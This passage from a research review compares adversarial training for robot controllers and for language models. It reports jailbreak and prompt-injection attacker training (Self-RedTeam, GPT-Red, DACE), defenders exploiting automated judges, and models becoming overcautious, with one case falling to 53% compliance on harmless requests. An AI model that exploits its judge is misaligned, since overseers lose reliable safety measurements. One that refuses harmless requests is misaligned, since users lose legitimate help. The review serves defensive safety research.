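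| Training | No disturbance | Constant force of 6 | Worst combination of masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |

Training with random masses improved performance when the masses changed but worsened it when a force acted on the pole. The training ranges covered all the masses in the test, which favours this method. RARL trained the policy against forces, but it did almost exactly as well as ordinary training even in the force test, so the adversary seems to have contributed nothing on this easy task.

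On the harder task with two linked poles, training with random masses led to a lower cost than RARL when there was no disturbance in the test, but RARL did better under a force of 4. In the mass tests, RARL did worst when the lower link was light and the upper one heavy. Its cost of 6.75 there was the highest of the six main methods, while training with Tessler and colleagues' takeover adversary gave the lowest, 1.65.

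Every method trained for 100,000 steps, but RARL's protagonist learned during only about half of them because the players took turns learning, ten episodes at a time. A longer run might have helped RARL more than the other methods.

The aircraft experiments by Marquis and colleagues have the opposite imbalance. The researchers gave the protagonist the same number of updates in adversarial and random training, but the adversary also needed its own episodes. Each update used 8 × 2,048 = 16,384 simulated steps, so over 500 rounds random training used about 8.2 million steps and adversarial training about 16.4 million. Matching the compute would take 1,000 rounds of random training. That probably would not have closed the gap, since the mean error under random training rose slightly between 100 and 500 rounds.

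In Vinitsky and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiments, the range of frictions affected whether domain randomisation did better than training against a population of adversaries. Together, these studies don't show that either method is generally better. Domain randomisation seems the natural first choice when engineers can list the uncertain settings and estimate their ranges, unless failures depend on a particular sequence of disturbances.

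### Simulation and hardware

Marquis and colleagues also compared their longest-trained aircraft controller with a conventional one across 1,000 simulated flights per condition. The trained controller's mean distance from the path was 2.29 m with random errors and 2.77 m with adversarial errors. For the conventional controller, the figures were 4.98 m and 5.96 m.

The learned controller had lower errors than the conventional one both with and without the adversary. But the adversary raised both controllers' errors by about a fifth, so the learned controller's advantage doesn't come from greater resistance to attack. The adversary had trained against a conventional controller of the same type as the one tested, so the learned controller never faced an adversary trained to exploit it.

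Evidence from real machines is scarcer. The strongest comes from Zhang, Cao and colleagues' humanoid experiments, where adversarial training raised the number of successful walks from 64 to 90 out of 100. The standard error of that difference is about 6 walks, so luck in individual walks probably doesn't explain it, though a lucky training run might. Zhai and colleagues compared their quadcopter's policy only with a conventional controller, so their results don't separate the effect of the adversary from that of learning in general.

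The walks on real terrain tested the policies under changed physics but not against a new adversary. Training an adversary on hardware for 20 million steps, as long as Gleave and colleagues trained theirs, would take 111 hours of continuous operation at 50 steps per second, and the robot would fall repeatedly. Researchers could instead train the adversary in simulation and then use it on the real robot, but it would be adapted to the simulator's errors and so might miss weaknesses that exist only in the real machine.

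### What does robustness cost in normal conditions?

A perfectly trained robust policy can't have better nominal performance than a perfectly trained ordinary one, because ordinary training maximises exactly that:

```
J(μ*, no adversary)  ≤  max over μ of J(μ, no adversary)
```

A robust controller may lose little performance when there is no disturbance. In the one-state linear system that Zhang, Hu and Başar used, the best controller without a disturbance is K = −5.20, with a cost of 32.2. The robust equilibrium controller, K = −5.50, has a cost of 32.9 without a disturbance. In the worst case, the cost is 35.5 for the first controller and 34.0 for the robust one. The robust controller's cost is therefore about 2% higher without a disturbance and 4% lower in the worst case.

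Training with an adversary sometimes improves nominal performance, as it did for Pinto and colleagues' best policies on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. By the inequality above, ordinary training must have failed to find the best policy on these tasks. The adversary may have helped by making the protagonist explore more.

In Lee and Lee's single-pole task, adversarial training made performance much worse even without a disturbance. Policies trained with the takeover adversary had a cost of 4.24, about seven times that of ordinary training, and those trained with the mixture adversary had a cost of 8.17. Both also had higher costs than ordinary training under a force of 6 and at the worst masses, so they gained no robustness. The same adversaries had improved nominal performance on most of the other robots that Tessler and colleagues tested, so their effect has to be measured for each task.

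Many of these differences are hard to measure because researchers train few policies with each method. If returns vary between seeds with standard deviation s, and each method has n seeds, the difference between two methods' average returns has a standard error of s·√(2/n). A difference of twice that size is a common threshold for ruling out chance.

| Seeds per method | Smallest difference that reaches the threshold |
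|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 s |
| 5 | 1.26 s |
| 10 | 0.89 s |
| 20 | 0.63 s |

With five seeds on Walker-Run, where s is about 50 for several methods, two methods must differ by about 63 points to reach the threshold. Running more test episodes doesn't make up for having few seeds. Marquis and colleagues flew each policy 1,000 times, which measures each policy's average performance precisely, but they had only four policies per setting.

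## Does adversarial training work for language models?

Language models face deliberate attackers as well as unfamiliar conditions. In a jailbreak, a user words a harmful request so that a model trained to refuse it answers anyway. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or email, hoping that an agent (a language model that can use tools such as a browser) will follow them. Since 2025, several groups have trained one model to write such attacks while another learns to resist them. They usually call the adversary the attacker and the protagonist the defender.

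### What changes when the actions are text

An action is now a sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible prompts of 50 tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. Researchers therefore start both players from trained language models and usually penalise them for drifting away:

```
objective = reward − β·log(probability of the text now / probability under the starting model)
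```

Against a fixed opponent, the best policy then writes each text with

```
probability ∝ (probability under the starting model)·exp(reward/β)
```

The penalty resembles the partly random adversary in QARL, except that a large β brings the attacker back to fluent text instead of random actions. It works as a soft adversary budget. If the starting model is a million times less likely to write one attack than another, the unlikely attack needs about 13.8β more reward to become equally common.

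The order of play also changes, because a robot and its adversary act at the same moment, while a language model reads the attack before answering. In the game of strides and pushes, a protagonist that saw the push first could guarantee a payoff of 2 instead of 1.5, without randomising. The language model does see the prompt first, but its difficulty is working out what the prompt is for.

Attackers also have little to learn from at the start. Many of these methods compare the rewards of several attempts at the same task instead of using a critic. If an attack works 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts contains a success only 15% of the time, and the attacker learns nothing from a group in which all 16 fail equally. Several papers train the attacker before the game starts, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) does so to stop the defender from dominating.

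### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use a single set of weights for both players. Their method, Self-RedTeam, works as follows:

```
repeat:
    pick a seed request (half are harmful, half harmless)
    attacker: rewrite the request, keeping its intent
    defender: answer the rewritten request
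    judge:    decide whether the request is harmful, whether the answer
              is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal
    update the shared model on the rewards of both roles
```

The judge is another language model. The defender earns reward for giving harmless answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and loses reward for the opposite. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, plus a bonus for keeping the seed's intent. The same model plays both roles, and in each it reasons privately before it writes. Because it learns from opposite rewards, the program normalises each role's rewards separately, which the researchers found critical.

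They also prove a safety guarantee, using the same argument as the equilibrium guarantee for robots. Suppose that refusing always earns zero. At an equilibrium (π_A\*, π_D\*),

```
r(any prompt, π_D*) ≥ J(π_A*, π_D*) ≥ J(π_A*, always refuse) = 0
```

so the judge rates the defender's answer to every prompt as safe. But a model that refuses everything meets the same bound, and the bound is only as good as the judge. The attacker's bonus also falls outside the zero-sum game that the theorem describes.

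The experiments used 26,000 seeds and five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. The last column shows how often a grader preferred the model's answers to ordinary requests over those of a reference model.

| Training | Attack success | Disguised harmless requests answered | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
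| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and ordinary conversations | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and ordinary conversations | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play made the model much harder to attack than training on a fixed set of attacks did. Adding ordinary conversations restored the quality of its answers but reduced its robustness somewhat. Self-play also used 50% more training samples and took 44 to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks, so part of its advantage may come from extra training.

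### Attacks hidden in web pages

Prompt injection has a more natural adversary budget, because a real attacker controls only part of what the agent reads. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained agents to carry out tasks on web pages while protecting invented personal data. At each of up to five steps, the attacker adds a passage to the page, and then the agent chooses what to click or type.

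| Outcome | Attacker's reward | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks personal data | +1 | −1 |
| The agent completes the task | −1 | +1 |
| The agent fails or runs out of steps | −1 | −1 |

The researchers call this a zero-sum game, but both players lose in the last row. The attacker therefore has no reason to settle for confusing the agent, which would teach the agent little about protecting data. A program detects leaks by searching the agent's commands for the data. This leaves no judge model for either player to fool, though the search could miss disguised data.

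The attacker and the agent have separate weights, both based on Gemma 3 12B in one set of runs and on Qwen3 14B in another. They begin by imitating successful episodes from larger models. The agent then trains against attackers drawn from all earlier rounds, while the attacker trains only against the latest agent.

Wang and colleagues tested the final agent from each method against the final attacker from every method, with three seeds. The agent trained with their own method leaked least against every attacker. However, when they paired agents and attackers from the same stage of training, attacks succeeded more often late in training than early on, so the attacker was improving faster than the agent.

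On AgentDojo, a separate benchmark with its own tasks and attacks, the gains were small. The attack success rate fell from 6.3% to 5.4% for Gemma and from 1.6% to 1.4% for Qwen. Without the population of earlier attackers, the Gemma agent's rate was 6.6%, which the researchers take as evidence that the population is critical. But SPAG, an older self-play method they adapted for comparison, also reached 5.4% without a population.

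### Attackers that repeat themselves

An attacker facing a frozen defender gains nothing by varying a trick that reliably works. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker this way, 86% of its attacks ended up using one tactic from a list of 35. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The self-play attacks were also far less predictable to the starting model. The researchers interpret this as novelty, but it could also be a sign of garbled text.

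An attacker can collapse onto a narrow class of attacks even when its defender keeps learning. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections, using about as much computing as the company uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. In early runs against a single learning defender, the attacker often collapsed in this way. The team then trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses, which encouraged it to probe each one. In one test with nine frozen defenders, attacks found against one often failed against others.

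Collapse can leave an attacker weaker than it was before training. *MAGIC* (2026) uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. In *DACE* (2026), Yu, Wen and colleagues tested MAGIC's attacker on four models it had not trained against. The attacker's success rate was 33% before training, 44% after 150 steps and 14% after 300.

Their own method, DACE, sorts attacks into 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack. It rewards the attacker for spreading its attacks across the cells:

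```
bonus = entropy gained by adding this attack / largest gain any attack could bring
```

Negative values count as zero. Suppose there are only three cells, and they hold three, one and no stored attacks. A new attack earns a bonus of 1 in the empty cell, 0.29 in the cell with one attack and 0 in the cell with three. Dividing by the largest possible gain keeps the bonus from shrinking as the store grows.

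After 300 steps, DACE's attacker succeeded 68% of the time against the same four models. In the last 15 steps, its attacks reached 88% of the cells, compared with 46% for MAGIC. But the entropy of the attacks' distribution over cells was almost the same, equivalent to an even spread over about 32 cells for DACE and 29 for MAGIC, so most of DACE's extra cells held few attacks. DACE's attacker reports which cell its own attack belongs to, so it could earn a bonus by giving a false label. Yu and colleagues later audited the labels for this.

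To stop the defender from forgetting, DACE replays attacks that succeeded earlier. If an attack has s successes and f failures, its estimated chance of success is (1 + s)/(2 + s + f). Both counts shrink by 10% each round, so older results count for less as the defender changes. DACE favours attacks with high estimates but sometimes picks ones it has rarely tried. Attacks from earlier rounds succeeded less than 2% of the time against later defenders.

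### Defenders that refuse too much

A model that refused everything would be safe but useless. Self-RedTeam therefore makes half of its seeds harmless and rewards the attacker when the defender refuses one of them. MAGIC has a similar reward.

This reward wasn't always enough to keep models answering harmless requests. Before self-play, Llama 3.1 8B answered 98% of harmless requests that were worded to look suspicious. After self-play without private reasoning, it answered only 53%. When the training also included private reasoning and ordinary conversations, it answered 94%. Liu and colleagues credit the reasoning, but the conversations may also have helped. Some rival defences reduce compliance much more. LLM-LAT cut the same model's compliance on another set of harmless requests from 92% to less than 1%.

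*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) instead gives the two players separate weights, allows rewards that don't add up to zero, and keeps both players close to their starting models. The defender learns to respond to a harmful request with safe information on a related subject instead of just refusing.

Another advantage of separate weights is that the deployed model doesn't have to learn to write attacks. But no comparison here changes only whether the players share weights, so it's unclear whether sharing them makes the defender less robust.

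### Rewards that the players can exploit

Players scored by an automatic judge tend to find its mistakes, just as SAC's actor tends to find actions that its critic overrates. The attacker gains when the judge wrongly labels an answer harmful, and the defender gains when the judge misses real harm. False alarms can also teach the defender to refuse harmless requests.

In one task described by Wallace and colleagues, the defender had to avoid emojis and symbols. The automatic check also rejected Chinese characters, so an attacker could win by asking for a reply in Chinese. To limit cheating, the team gives no reward for attacks that break the rules on what the attacker may edit. They also reject jailbreaks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the model to translate or reformat it.

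To test whether the model was exploiting its judge, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and scored it with the original one. It did better than the model trained with the original judge on eight of eleven measures, tied on one, and did worse on two, both of which measured compliance with harmless requests. This is good evidence that the safety gains don't depend entirely on one judge, although the two judges may make some of the same errors.

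The DACE results suggest that the choice of judge still matters a lot. The table shows how often models gave harmful answers to plain requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, as scored by the judge used in training and by GPT-4o.

| Model | Training judge, before | Training judge, after | GPT-4o, before | GPT-4o, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.0% | 0.9% | 25.6% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.4% | 0.4% | 17.8% | 4.1% |
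| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4% | 0.9% | 26.7% | 5.6% |

DACE removed 90 to 96% of the harmful answers according to the training judge, but 52 to 79% according to GPT-4o. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two judges agreed almost exactly before training and differed widely afterwards, as one would expect if the defender had learned to exploit the training judge. The two evaluations may also have differed in other ways, which could explain part of the gap. When Yu and colleagues rescored their models with two other judges, DACE still did better than MAGIC, but this doesn't show that the absolute rates are right.

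### Did anyone attack the finished models afresh?

The main tests of Self-RedTeam and DACE used existing automated attacks, some of which revise a prompt after seeing the defender's reply. These are harder to resist than a fixed list of prompts, but testing with them provides weaker evidence than retraining an adversary against the model. One of these attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded against the original Qwen2.5-7B 75% of the time. Its success rate fell to 67% after Self-RedTeam, 55% after MAGIC and 43% after DACE. An attack that could use several turns of conversation and try ten strategies per request still succeeded on 79% of requests against the DACE model, down from 95% for the original.

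Yu and colleagues also tested defenders against attackers not used in their training. MAGIC's final attacker beat MAGIC's defender only 4% of the time, but an untrained attacker succeeded 10.5% of the time and DACE's attacker 16%. Against DACE's defender, DACE's final attacker succeeded 5% of the time and the untrained one 10%. The researchers see these low rates as a sign that DACE's defence is strong. But the untrained attacker beat DACE's defender more often than any trained attacker did, so the defender may partly have learned to recognise the style of trained attackers.

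*Learning to Inject* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to write prompt injections. The attacker succeeded 22% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model fine-tuned to resist such injections, while attacks based on fixed templates failed completely. A newly trained attacker can therefore find weaknesses that fixed attacks miss. Meta-SecAlign had not been trained against an attacker that was also learning, so the result doesn't show how well that kind of training protects a model.

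In the largest test, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 partly on attacks written by GPT-Red, which had trained against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red then wrote new attacks on GPT-5.6, which it could test and revise. On a copy of a public prompt-injection contest, fewer than 4% succeeded. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a summary on the company's website, reports that GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, those placed in the user's own message. The summary also says that the model doesn't refuse legitimate requests more often, but gives no figures.

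GPT-Red could adapt its prompts to GPT-5.6, but OpenAI does not report training GPT-Red further against that model. GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks, which makes this test easier for it than one with a new attacker.

Wallace and colleagues also replayed attacks that people had written for the contest, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them except one that the grader had wrongly marked as a success. But people had written those attacks against earlier models, so replaying them doesn't show what skilled people could do if they could study GPT-5.6 and adapt to its replies. In the same contest scenarios, human attacks had succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 13% of cases, while GPT-Red's attacks had succeeded in 84%. Part of that difference may come from GPT-Red's practice attempts, because GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had no practice and much better when it did.
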